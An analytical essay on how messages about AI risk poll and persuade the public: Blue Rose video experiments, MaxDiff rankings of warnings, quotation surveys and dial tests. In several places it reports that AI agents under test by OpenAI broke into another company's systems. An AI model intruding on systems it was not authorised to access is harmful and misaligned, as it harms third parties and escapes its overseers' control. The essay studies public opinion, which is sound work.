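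FrameWorks also argues that many people see AI as opposed to humans, which feeds their fear of losing jobs to it and makes it hard for them to see the people who design and use it. On this view, saying "AI will replace you" could keep people from holding the companies responsible, and naming the companies would correct that. But FrameWorks has different aims from many AI safety campaigners. It counts it as a success when people stop worrying that AI will take over the world, which a group warning about extinction would consider a failure. It also recommends telling people early on that AI isn't conscious, partly because this reassures them.

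### "They work for the bots"

The evidence most favorable to blaming elites comes from Blue Rose Research, the Democratic pollster David Shor's firm. Its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* pools experiments on more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos, tested in surveys between January 2025 and March 2026. For each video, the firm estimated how much watching it increased support for Democrats. Videos in a category it calls "AI-specific populism" did better than those on other topics. The text of the slide reporting this result gives neither the average effect nor the number of videos in the category.

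The firm prints one example script, which opens with the claims that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and that what happens next is a choice. The speaker says "they" would let corporations fire everyone and keep the profits. The speaker offers an "American Stability Plan" instead, which would give anyone who loses a job to AI a new job, income protection up to $250,000, premium-free healthcare, and a guarantee that they will keep their home. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for the plan. The line "They work for the bots. We work for you." appears near the end of the script.

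Unlike the speeches about tycoons, this script has all four parts of a replacement message about workers. The harm is mass unemployment, the victim is "you", the culprits are corporations and the politicians who serve them, and the word "choice" presents the harm as deliberate. The line about bots also suggests a contest between humans and machines, though viewers would not think the machines are in charge.

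But the script also offers viewers a guaranteed job, healthcare and a house, which many people would vote for whether or not AI came into it. To find out what the accusation added, Blue Rose would have had to test the same plan with a blander introduction. The plan also doesn't regulate AI. It would compensate people afterwards, but it wouldn't slow AI down, test it or ban any use of it. The video could therefore persuade viewers to vote Democrat without making them care about the laws that AI safety campaigners want.

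The comparison between topics has another weakness. Viewers were randomly assigned to videos, so the estimate for each video is unbiased, but the AI videos might differ from the others in more than topic. They might have better scripts, more appealing presenters or more generous promises than videos about, say, abortion, and any of these could explain why they did well.

Populism looks less effective in another set of slides from the same firm, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced with the climate coalition America Is All In. The slides report tests of messages for candidates for governor. A message saying that people, not machines, should make important decisions about healthcare, job applications and legal rights raised support by 1.9 points, in the 95th percentile. A promise to protect people from AI scams raised it by 1.7 points, and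 a message that machines should not steal or replace human creativity raised it by 1.3. An attack on "Trump and Big Tech Billionaires" over data centres raised it by only 0.6 points, in the 30th percentile.

These gaps are small, and the slides give no margins of error, so the exact order may mean little. If the difference is real, the policies offered might explain it. The populist video promises people an income and a home, and the attack on billionaires promises "common-sense guardrails on data centers". The messages about human decisions and creativity are more interesting for campaigners, because both object to machines taking over something people do and both propose rules for AI. The message about human decisions also blames corporations for "hiding behind algorithms".

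### ITIF's objections

*Polling as Propaganda*, from the technology think tank ITIF, attacks the first set of slides. Most of its objections concern the survey percentages that accompany the video results. In one question, 58% preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and 20% preferred incentives for companies to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. Gizmodo reported that the public "overwhelmingly favored workers". ITIF calls the choice false because new technology can also raise workers' living standards, and it has a point. The question shows which of two combinations people dislike less, but not how many would support a particular law.

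The slides contain a better example of the problem than any ITIF gives. In the same March survey, 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose their job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job in the next year at all. Taken literally, more people worry about losing a job to AI than about losing one for any reason. Mentioning AI seems to prompt worry that people would not otherwise express, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much they worry about AI when nobody asks.

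ITIF's criticism about priming is less convincing. It says Blue Rose first presented the economy as "rigged" and then treated the 64% who agreed as confirmation. But much of the language it objects to is commentary for people reading the slides. The question itself also offered the view that things are "mostly fair for everyone", and Blue Rose asked it in December, three months before the survey about workers and technology companies.

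ITIF also accuses the firm of burying the finding that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI and 41% pessimistic, while promoting the 69% who think an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both findings appear on the same slide, along with a third that ITIF omits. Asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. Each side can cite a figure that supports its view, which is a reason not to rely on any single one.

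None of this affects the randomised comparison. A leading question biases a percentage, but if everyone answers the same question and only some have seen the video, the difference between the two groups still measures the video's effect. The firm's wish for Democrats to win doesn't change the random assignment either, although it may influence which results the firm publishes, and it explains why the outcome is support for a party.

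The claim about 75% of jobs is a more serious problem. ITIF says it has no credible empirical basis, and the script gives no source for it. The experiment still measures the video's effect on viewers, but part of that effect may come from a frightening number that a careful campaign could not use. Survey respondents also don't hear an opponent point out the error. A campaign that wanted to use a defensible estimate instead would have to test the new version.

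### Your job or everyone's jobs

The Blue Rose script tells viewers that "your job" and "my job" are at risk, and a slogan like "they want to replace you" is just as personal. Some evidence suggests that making the threat personal is a mistake. The University of Florida's *How the Perceived Economic Risk of Workplace AI Affects Sharing of Risk* summarises a 2022 experiment by Alex Kirkpatrick, Jay Hmielowski and Amanda Boyd, who compared a story about AI's effect on "your income" with one about its effect on "economies everywhere". The "economies everywhere" story made AI feel more personally relevant to readers.

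People who found AI more relevant also saw greater economic risks in it, and those who saw greater risks were more willing to share the story. These later links are only correlations, like the one between credibility and support for regulation in Johanna's study. The Florida study did not measure support for regulation, and it appeared two months before ChatGPT, when AI at work seemed more remote than it does now.

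Later experiments fit the idea that people respond to job loss as a problem for the country. Ladreit's treatment made Americans more anxious about automation's effect on American jobs in general but not on their own occupations. In the three-country experiment, none of the speeches significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job, even though the pessimistic speech made many more of them mention job losses. That speech also raised willingness to sign the petition to protect workers by 7.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.2 points among people not in employment, education or training, the groups with the least to lose. Blue-collar workers became, if anything, less willing. Battiston and colleagues looked at many subgroups, so some of these differences may be flukes.

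A vivid personal threat may work differently. Battiston and colleagues cite an unpublished experiment in which Massimo Anelli and co-authors showed workers videos of AI models performing the main tasks of their own occupations. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, including AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. These restrictive policies are closer to what campaigners want. Watching a machine do your job is much harder to dismiss than reading that it might, so it would be worth testing whether a slogan alone has any of this effect.

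A newer trial could show whether a message about technology replacing labour affects support for AI regulation. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) plan to show 1,500 people one of three videos, about technology replacing labour, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated topic, and then measure their support for AI regulation. The trial was registered in June, with no results posted at that time. With about 500 people per video, it will probably not detect an effect as small as the 405-word risk article's effect on support for regulation. Some participants will also read that AI may enrich the wealthy households that own most businesses and computing infrastructure, but only after they answer the questions about regulation, so the trial won't test whether that message changes their support.

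## Rankings of AI risk messages by how compelling people find them

Battiston and colleagues needed more than 11,000 people to compare three speeches. Campaigners with 18 slogans to test can't afford an experiment on that scale, so they often ask a smaller group to rank the slogans instead. The best-documented ranking of AI warnings comes from the Seismic Foundation (which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk), the agency Blue State and the European think tank Centre for Future Generations. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues report that messages about jobs and children did best and messages about existential risk did worst. Campaigners now cite the result as a reason not to lead with extinction.

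### Choosing the best and worst of four

When researchers ask people to rate a warning from 1 to 7, many give a 6 or 7 to anything they broadly agree with, so every message looks successful. Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, avoids this problem by showing people a few messages at a time and asking them to pick the most and least compelling in each set.

Each person in the American survey answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random. That makes 60 showings per person, or about 3.3 for each message. Across 1,063 people, each message appeared roughly 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is:

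score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

A message that people always picked as best would score +1, and one they always picked as worst would score −1. The counts in this table are invented.

| Message | Times shown | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,500 | 1,400 | 500 | +0.26 |
| B | 3,500 | 875 | 875 | 0 |
| C | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
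| D | 3,500 | 500 | 1,300 | −0.23 |

Messages B and C have the same score for different reasons. People picked B as often as they would have by choosing at random, while they nearly always picked C as either their favourite or their least favourite. A campaigner who wants to rouse a committed minority might prefer C, but one who needs votes from both parties should probably avoid it.

Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero. A score of zero means that a message is typical of the set. Adding six dull messages would have raised the average score of the original 18 without making them any more convincing. A message in last place might still be quite compelling if the other 17 are more so.

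### Jobs first, extinction last

The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes and kept them similar in length. They weighted the results so that the sample matched the country on gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

| Theme | Overall result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | Strongest among people aged 65 and over |
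| Children | Also high, with the least variation between messages | Strong among women and people aged 65 and over; second choice of people without children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst | Strongest at ages 25–34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as worst, largely because of one message | Stronger at ages 35–44 |
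| Existential risk | Lowest average score | Fourth of six at ages 18–24 |

The article's abstract overstates the results when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The theme came last or second to last in most groups, but the youngest adults ranked it above two others. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications practitioner's proposal for a free messaging toolkit on AI safety, repeats the overstatement, saying that existential risk did worst in "every demographic group". The difference hardly matters for a national campaign, but it could mislead a group that organises on university campuses.

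With about 3,500 showings per message, chance would rarely move a score by more than about 0.03. The small number of messages is a bigger problem, because only three sentences represent everything a campaigner might say about a theme. One of the mental health messages told a short story in which AI was a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Its low score accounts for the theme's entire negative score, since the other two messages averaged zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the phrasing, because messages about jobs and children beat the others however they were phrased. That seems fair for those two themes, but it's less clear that extinction would stay in last place if someone wrote three better sentences about it.

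None of the six themes was replacement. The jobs messages come closest, in the sense of replacing workers, and the existential risk messages share an outcome with replacing the species, but neither theme is about anyone wanting that outcome. The article compares persuasive tactics and finds that spelling out a risk works better for jobs and children than appealing to a consensus or telling a vivid story. It doesn't discuss blaming someone as a tactic, and the therapist message describes a harm and a victim without identifying a culprit.

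Inequality is the nearest theme to a corporate-power message, so its low score is weak evidence that campaigns relying on resentment of the rich may do poorly. But people who find "AI will widen the gap between rich and poor" dull could still be furious at a named executive who says he looks forward to it. Researchers could test this inexpensively with MaxDiff by putting "AI could take your job", "AI companies are building machines that could take your job" and "AI companies want machines to take your job" into the same set, along with three matching messages about the human species, to see whether the claim about what the companies want changes a message's ranking.

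### Winning a ranking without persuading anyone

A high ranking would not show that a message persuades people. Suppose 100 people choose between a warning about jobs and a warning about extinction. Seventy already support a law on AI because they fear for jobs, and they all pick the jobs warning. Of the 30 who oppose the law, 20 also pick the jobs warning because it sounds familiar, but they still oppose the law. The other 10 had never heard the extinction argument. They find it alarming, pick it, and come to support the law.

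People find the jobs warning more compelling than the extinction warning by 90 to 10. But support for the law would be 70% whether or not people read the jobs warning, so its persuasion effect is zero, while the extinction warning has an effect of 10 points.

This example is deliberately extreme. The three-country experiment on automation showed that warnings about jobs persuade some people, and rankings and experiments may often agree. But a ranking has no comparison group that saw no message, so you can't tell from a ranking alone when the two disagree.

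Trippenbach and colleagues also variously describe the message people chose as the most compelling, the most persuasive, and the most likely to make them act. These can be different messages. The researchers' own focus groups suggested that people who worry about their jobs tend to think about retraining and rarely about politics, even though that theme came first in a test of what would make people act. People may also be poor at predicting what will move them. In two large experiments in which AI systems tried to persuade people, researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour such as signing petitions.

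Even a jobs message that gets people to act may lead them to demand laws that don't serve a safety campaigner's goals. The survey didn't ask what laws people wanted after reading about jobs or children. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about immediate harms will lead to broader rules. Their main example is the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Anger about these deaths could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against a catastrophe. They admit that the pressure could instead produce only something like an age limit for chatbots. The link to broader rules looks weaker still for job loss, since a worker who fears automation might be satisfied with unemployment pay or a tax on robots, and neither makes AI systems safer.

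### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they reject the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself seems unrealistic. Finally, people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

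The survey doesn't test any of these theories directly, because it recorded which messages people preferred but not why. The researchers say they borrowed the theories from other fields. Still, some of the article's evidence fits one theory better than another.

People's aversion to thinking about death doesn't explain the ranking well. Weapons of mass destruction also kill enormous numbers of people, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. The researchers discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion, and argue that it worked because audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This supports the idea that people need something familiar to relate a risk to. But if reminders of death put people off, those pictures and memories should have made the film less effective.

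Their example of a message too stark to work is "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", which is also the title of the book that the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had come to hear about. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk afterwards and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The message did not put off the newcomers, though this self-selected audience may be unusually willing to think about death.

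The survey provides almost no evidence about the exponential growth explanation. To test it, researchers would need to check whether people who understand compounding respond more to warnings about extinction, or write a warning that doesn't depend on rapid progress.

Lack of personal connection is the most plausible of the three, since jobs and children are parts of ordinary life. However, people aged 65 and over, most of whom are presumably retired, responded most strongly to messages about jobs, and people without children ranked the children theme second. The researchers suggest that older people are thinking of their grandchildren. If so, people care about harms they can easily picture happening to someone they love, and not necessarily to themselves. Similarly, in the three-country experiment, the pessimistic speech made only older people more willing to sign a petition to protect workers.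 The message "they want to replace you" might therefore work better if it were about the audience's grandchildren instead.

The researchers also say that the public considers a catastrophe unlikely, but that can't fully explain why people passed over the extinction messages. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, the same month as the ranking. 53% said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. Many of the people who passed over the extinction messages must therefore have thought extinction was a real possibility. Perhaps, like some of Johanna's readers, they doubted that anything would prevent it. The survey could have asked them about this.

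### The British study that Andrew Ng described

Warnings about extinction also largely failed in Britain, according to Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who objects to this kind of message testing. His *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026) describes a large study in which an unnamed British group tested messages "designed to raise alarm about AI". Ng reported that messages about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage resonated better.

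The study is almost certainly Social Change Lab's trial. The country, month and results all match, and the lab's proposal on Manifund lists AI warfare among the harms it meant to test. One mismatch is that Ng says harm to children motivates people to act, whereas *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says the trial left out children's use of AI companions. He may also have been drawing on a second study, such as the American ranking.

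The British trial is better evidence than the American ranking of what moves people, because the researchers randomly assigned the harm each person read about. Extinction came last in both countries, under different methods, so its low rank is less likely to be an accident of wording. The top results are harder to compare, because environmental damage came first in Britain but wasn't among the six themes in the American ranking, where jobs came first. An American trial would help, and the lab's original budget included one, but according to the essay nobody has yet run a representative experiment on what mobilises Americans.

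In Britain, people's concern about a risk also did not match their willingness to act on it. According to the essay, more people in Seismic's earlier five-country survey worried about AI replacing human relationships than about AI and jobs. In the British trial, however, harm to relationships mobilised people less than job loss did. A message about AI companions replacing human relationships may therefore describe what worries people most, yet get fewer of them to sign anything than a message about jobs would.

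The essay reports that willingness to act in the trial was associated with concern for other people, a sense that the harm is happening now, and anger, which was the only emotion that predicted action. Anger is the most interesting of these for the replacement message because people usually need someone to be angry with, and they tend to be angrier at a person who means them harm than at one who is careless. But the link between anger and action is only a correlation, and people who already sign petitions may be angrier in general.

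The essay's account also warrants some caution because it conflicts with two of its sources. It credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that extinction messages fail because they leave no hero or victim to root for, but their third explanation is about personal connection. It also says Seismic found that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, while Seismic's researchers write that such concern has held steady at around 60%.

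Some separate British evidence supports naming a culprit. *UK Compass*, a report on British voters, describes a test in which people rated how persuasive they found five policy messages. The most persuasive ones named who is responsible, what choice they are making, what is at stake and what should be done. Like the Blue Rose script, these messages present the harm as a choice but also propose a remedy, so it's hard to tell which element made them persuasive.

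### Whether a ranking from 2025 still holds

Message rankings can become outdated quickly. In 2023 an advocacy group called the Campaign for AI Safety tested different names for the technology it wanted to restrict. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarises Nirit Weiss-Blatt's account of the tests. Weiss-Blatt is a critic of such groups. "Dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and most people had probably never seen the word "superintelligent" outside science fiction. They have since had three years of news about it, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

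The American ranking is only a year old, but its researchers attribute much of it to what was in the news at the time. They think inflation and living costs lifted the messages about jobs, and fears about global security lifted the ones about weapons. News coverage may also have lifted the messages about children. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The survey took place two months later. In Britain, Social Change Lab noticed that anger about child safety surged in people's written answers during the week when the scandal over sexualised images from the chatbot Grok peaked.

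If news can make messages about children more compelling, it could do the same for messages about loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and in September Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction on front pages. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of such warnings. By the reasoning of Trippenbach and colleagues, these events should help, because people can now picture a real example when someone warns that AI could escape control. But hacking a company is far from killing everyone, so loss-of-control messages might rise in the ranking while extinction messages stay where they were. The 2025 ranking had no separate theme for loss of control, so a repeat would need to add one to detect this.

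*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the firm Engagious's report on messages tested that summer, still recommends mentioning the possibility of catastrophe. Its suggested script opens with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the July break-in, and only then raises catastrophe. MaxDiff respondents have to choose between these subjects, but a campaigner with two minutes to speak can use them all.

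## Surveys that quote technologists or ask about being replaced

Researchers wrote all 18 messages in the American ranking, but campaigners who accuse AI developers of wanting to replace people often quote the developers, so that the audience doesn't have to take the campaigner's word for it. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) comes closest to testing this approach. It reports a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, that asked almost 6,200 people about AI and included real quotations from public figures. The survey used a national sample and larger local samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Like the other surveys in this section, it measured agreement, not persuasion.

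### Five quotations without names

Toscano and Stone chose five quotations and showed them to voters in random order, without the speakers' names. The most popular was from Pope Leo XIV, who wants the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment". Nationally, 60% of voters agreed with it. The second most popular, with 44%, was from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, who calls AI "against the working man" and accuses it of "operating to install a rich and powerful elite".

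The other three speakers favour AI. Among respondents, 38% agreed with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, about his hopes for faster scientific progress, and 35% agreed with David Sacks, the investor serving as the White House's AI czar, about cutting red tape so that American companies win. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came last, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing with his statement that AI is possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created and that developing it is a "moral obligation".

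Hawley's 12-point lead over Andreessen is mildly encouraging for campaigners who want to attack elites. But the pope beat Hawley by 16 points without attacking anyone, probably because few people object to engineers having morals. Hawley's quotation also makes several charges at once, so a voter who thinks AI threatens workers but not "our most cherished ideals" may not know how to answer. Many people seem to have been unsure how to answer. Toscano and Stone report that the pope and Hawley had the highest net agreement (the share who agree minus the share who disagree). Hawley's must therefore have been higher than Altman's 20 points, which means that fewer than 24% disagreed with Hawley and about a third or more took neither side.

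Hawley's quotation is a corporate-power message. It describes an elite that benefits and a worker who loses, but it doesn't identify the elite or claim that anyone wants to replace the worker.

Andreessen's quotation is even further from successionism. It expresses accelerationism, the view that AI should be developed quickly and with few restrictions. Andreessen says we owe this "to ourselves, to our children, and to our future", so the intended beneficiaries are human. A successionist might want the same speed, but would also accept AI taking over from those children. Someone could hold either view without the other, wanting a slow and careful handover to machines or fast progress with humans in charge throughout. The 31% who disagreed with Andreessen therefore objected to lavish praise of AI, and citing them as a public verdict on replacing humanity would be misleading. A quotation that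 openly welcomed succession might well get more disagreement.

Toscano and Stone hid the speakers' names so that people would judge only the words. This makes sense for measuring which ideas are popular, because Democrats might otherwise reject Hawley's words simply because he is a Republican. But the effect of a replacement message depends on who is speaking. The claim that "succession to digital intelligence is inevitable" is just an odd opinion from an anonymous speaker, but it sounds more like a plan from someone who runs an AI laboratory and has the money and staff to carry it out. Hiding the name therefore makes the message less threatening. Names alone may not restore the threat, because many voters have presumably never heard of Andreessen. A description such as "a billionaire who invests in AI" might work better.

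People also seem to have mostly agreed with whatever matched their existing opinions. Early in the survey, 29% called AI intriguing or exciting, close to the 32% who later agreed with Andreessen. Toscano and Stone take the match as evidence that people were paying attention. If so, the people who agreed with the quotation were mainly those who already liked AI.

The survey did ask about laws. For example, 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, and about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children. But no comparison group answered these questions without seeing the quotations, so we can't tell whether the quotations from Hawley or Andreessen affected the answers. Two groups of about 3,100 people each would have been enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly three points.

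The same survey did include a randomised experiment, but it was about candidates. Each person considered a Democrat or a Republican who took one of three positions on AI, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Candidates of both parties gained support if they wanted to make companies liable for harms to children. In the most Republican states, Republican candidates lost support if they wanted to limit state regulation of AI. This suggests that a candidate's position on AI can affect votes, at least hypothetical ones, but it doesn't show that a quotation can persuade anyone to adopt the position.

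### An 80% vote for many things at once

The Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters used the word "replace". Voters were asked to choose between two statements in each of six pairs, and the sixth pair produced the institute's headline result of 80% to 10%. The full questionnaire, published as *AI Principles* (2026), shows that this pair covered much more than replacement.

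| Main subject of the pair, in order | "Replace" in the first statement? | Chose first statement | Chose second statement | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control and an off-switch | No | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Monopolies and concentrated power | No | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| Relationships, children and chatbots | Yes, as companions | 73% | 15% | 11% |
| Freedom and control over personal data | No | 73% | 13% | 14% |
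| Companies' responsibility for harm | No | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| All of these subjects together | Yes, without saying in what role | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The winning statement in the last pair begins "AI should serve people, not replace them". It then promises human control, clear limits, honest claims about what AI can do, less concentrated power, protection for children and families, privacy rights and liability for companies. A voter who cares only about protecting children, or only about privacy, has good reason to choose it.

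The poll's result can't be credited to the word "replace", because the question combines at least seven ideas. Pollsters call a question double-barrelled when it combines two. Suppose that 80 out of 100 voters chose the statement. If 35 chose it for human control, 20 for children, 15 for privacy and 10 for liability, deleting "not replace them" would lose none of them. If all 80 chose it because they were afraid of being replaced, the poll result would be the same.

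Another problem is that the losing statement supports fast progress, light regulation and letting markets decide, but doesn't defend replacing anyone. So the 10% who chose it weren't voting for replacement, and the other voters didn't have to reject replacement.

The first pair is the closest thing to a comparison, since human control won 77% there without any mention of replacing people. The full bundle did only three points better, and it came last, after voters had made five similar choices, so some may have wanted to be consistent. The one narrower pair that mentions replacement did slightly worse than the pair on control, but its second statement was also more attractive because it offered a tutor, coach or companion to anyone who wants one.

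The Future of Life Institute's summary describes the 80% as support for "keeping humans in charge" in its highlights and as rejection of a "race to replace" in a later heading. Both descriptions fit parts of the statement, but the first seems safer because more of the statement is about control, and control also polls well in surveys that don't mention replacement. For example, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems.

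The February poll was also long. After the six pairs, voters rated more than 30 principles, and some seem to have stopped reading carefully. Near the start, 1% strongly disagreed that operators must be able to shut powerful AI systems down. Later, 8% strongly disagreed that companies must not exploit children, and it is hard to believe that so many voters hold that view. Fatigue may also partly explain why fewer voters agreed that AI should not supplant family, friendship and other relationships (72%) than agreed with the shutdown principle (83%), since the relationships question came later.

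The institute's campaign already uses a successionist claim. The principles come from *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose preamble warns that AI could replace people as companions and caregivers, and then in most jobs. It adds that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". None of the six pairs mentions this fringe. The institute could easily have tested the sentence's effect by showing it to half the voters before asking about a ban on superintelligence, which 69% supported.

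### Rating the reasons separately

An earlier poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), avoided the bundling problem by asking 2,000 American adults to separately rate possible reasons not to develop AI that far exceeds the best humans. The ratings for replacement can therefore be compared with those for the other reasons.

| Reason not to develop superhuman AI | Called it a good reason | Among people who knew most about AI | Among people who knew least |
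|---|---|---|---|
| Possible extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates the technology | 65% | 75% | 48% |
| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 52% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 50% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises this poll under a heading that calls "replacement" and "extinction" the top reasons. That is true in a sense, but only two points separate the top five reasons, so the heading could equally have named loss of control and concentrated power. "Replacement" here means that AI makes the decisions, which is closer to loss of control than to losing a job or giving way to a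 successor species.

The ratings in the table differ much less between dangers than between groups of respondents. People who knew a lot about AI's current abilities found nearly every reason more convincing, and people who knew little were split on all of them. The answers seem to reflect a general attitude to AI more than a considered judgement about each danger. If so, replacing one danger with another in a message may not matter much. Between 22% and 24% called each danger a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI, but some of them may have misread the rating scale's double negative.

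None of these reasons involves anyone's intentions, and people rated them without reading a message that argued for any of them.

### Rejecting the futures that developers hope for

In November 2026, Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures in which AI does roughly what its developers want, rather than the failures that warnings about AI usually describe. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 65% opposed a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. It also reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The last two questions sound almost the same, so the eight-point gap between them shows how much wording can matter.

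Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right". This is plausible, but people may not have pictured the future that developers picture. Someone who reads "a world without work" might imagine being poor, and would then be rejecting a future where AI has gone wrong for them.

An earlier Blue Rose survey of 12,000 people, described in Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, asked about a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. The answers suggest that people's objections go beyond money. Even among younger people and non-voters, the groups most open to the idea, under 30% thought it would be good to be free to pursue their own interests. Most people believed that jobs provide dignity and purpose, and they preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income. But the most popular arrangement was for every citizen to own an equal share of the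 robots, so who benefits also matters to them.

The results on control are easier to accept because other surveys find the same thing when they ask about particular decisions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final call without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole, even though 72% have used at least one major AI tool.

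In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and about two-thirds expected AI in science and technology to let humanity "push beyond its current limits". This matters for messages that quote a successionist like Sutton, because the successors he imagines include augmented humans, and voters who hate the idea of machines in charge might be comfortable with those.

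### What this means for quoting developers' hopes

If people dislike even the successful futures, campaigners can report what some developers hope for and don't have to convince anyone that AI will go wrong.

But developers also have goals that people like. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that performs as well as human experts. Altman's quotation about scientific progress was the most popular of the three pro-AI quotations in Toscano and Stone's survey. A fair test of the message would include a reply from the developers, because a company accused of wanting to replace people would presumably point to cancer research, and people who heard about both goals might end up no more supportive of regulation than before.

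People can also dislike a future without expecting it. Toscano and Stone found that 47% of voters were not worried at all about AI taking their job within two years, and only 27% were fairly or very worried. Someone who hates the idea of a world without work but expects to keep their job has little reason to demand a law. The November results that Teslo reports also don't show whether people think developers want AI to replace humans as a species.

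In the November poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. This may still be compatible with the CBS News finding that Americans want AI slowed but not stopped, since people could keep the tools they already use if AI stopped advancing. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence might find the result encouraging, though pushing an imaginary button takes no sacrifice, and enforcing a real ban would be much harder.

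Teslo also describes a quotation that would suit a test of the replacement message much better than Andreessen's. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, predicted in an interview that AI will leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," he said. The harm he describes is people being replaced as workers, and he accepts part of the blame. But he predicts this future and doesn't say that he wants it, so even his remark is better evidence of recklessness than of intent. It could still be effective, since anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial.

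No pollster appears to have shown people a successionist quotation and then measured their support for a policy. The nearest attempt is from 2023, when YouGov worded a question about a six-month pause on some AI development in three ways. One version said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for the pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Support ranged only from 58% to 61%, so mentioning the technology leaders seems to have made little difference. But those leaders were warning about AI, and voters may react differently to a technologist who looks forward to AI replacing humanity.

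## Focus groups and moment-by-moment ratings

YouGov's question about a pause suggested that a warning from technology leaders made little difference, but it couldn't show why. Researchers can learn more about the reasons by watching people react to a message and then asking them about it. Engagious did this with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026, and again on 13 and 20 August. The July script relied on warnings from people who run AI companies. The August script replaced them with a true story about AI agents breaking into another company's systems.

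### How a dial test works

In a dial test, people move a slider to rate a message as they hear it. The research firms Diffusion and CPS Insights describe their version in *What the UK public thinks about AI* (2026), the full report of the *UK Compass* study. The slider ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50, and participants had to move it at least once every two seconds. Researchers plot the average position at each moment of the script to see which sentences people liked.

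Engagious has run its dial tests online since 2020, which lets it put people from different regions in the same group. *We solve messaging challenges* explains that the company uses the ratings to work out why a message did or didn't move people.

The line plots an average, so readers can't tell from it how many people reacted. If ten people are listening and the average rises from 50 to 60 during a sentence about jobs, all ten may have moved up by ten points, or two may have jumped to 100 while the other eight didn't move. A high score also doesn't show that the message persuaded anyone, because someone who has worried about jobs for years will push the slider up too.

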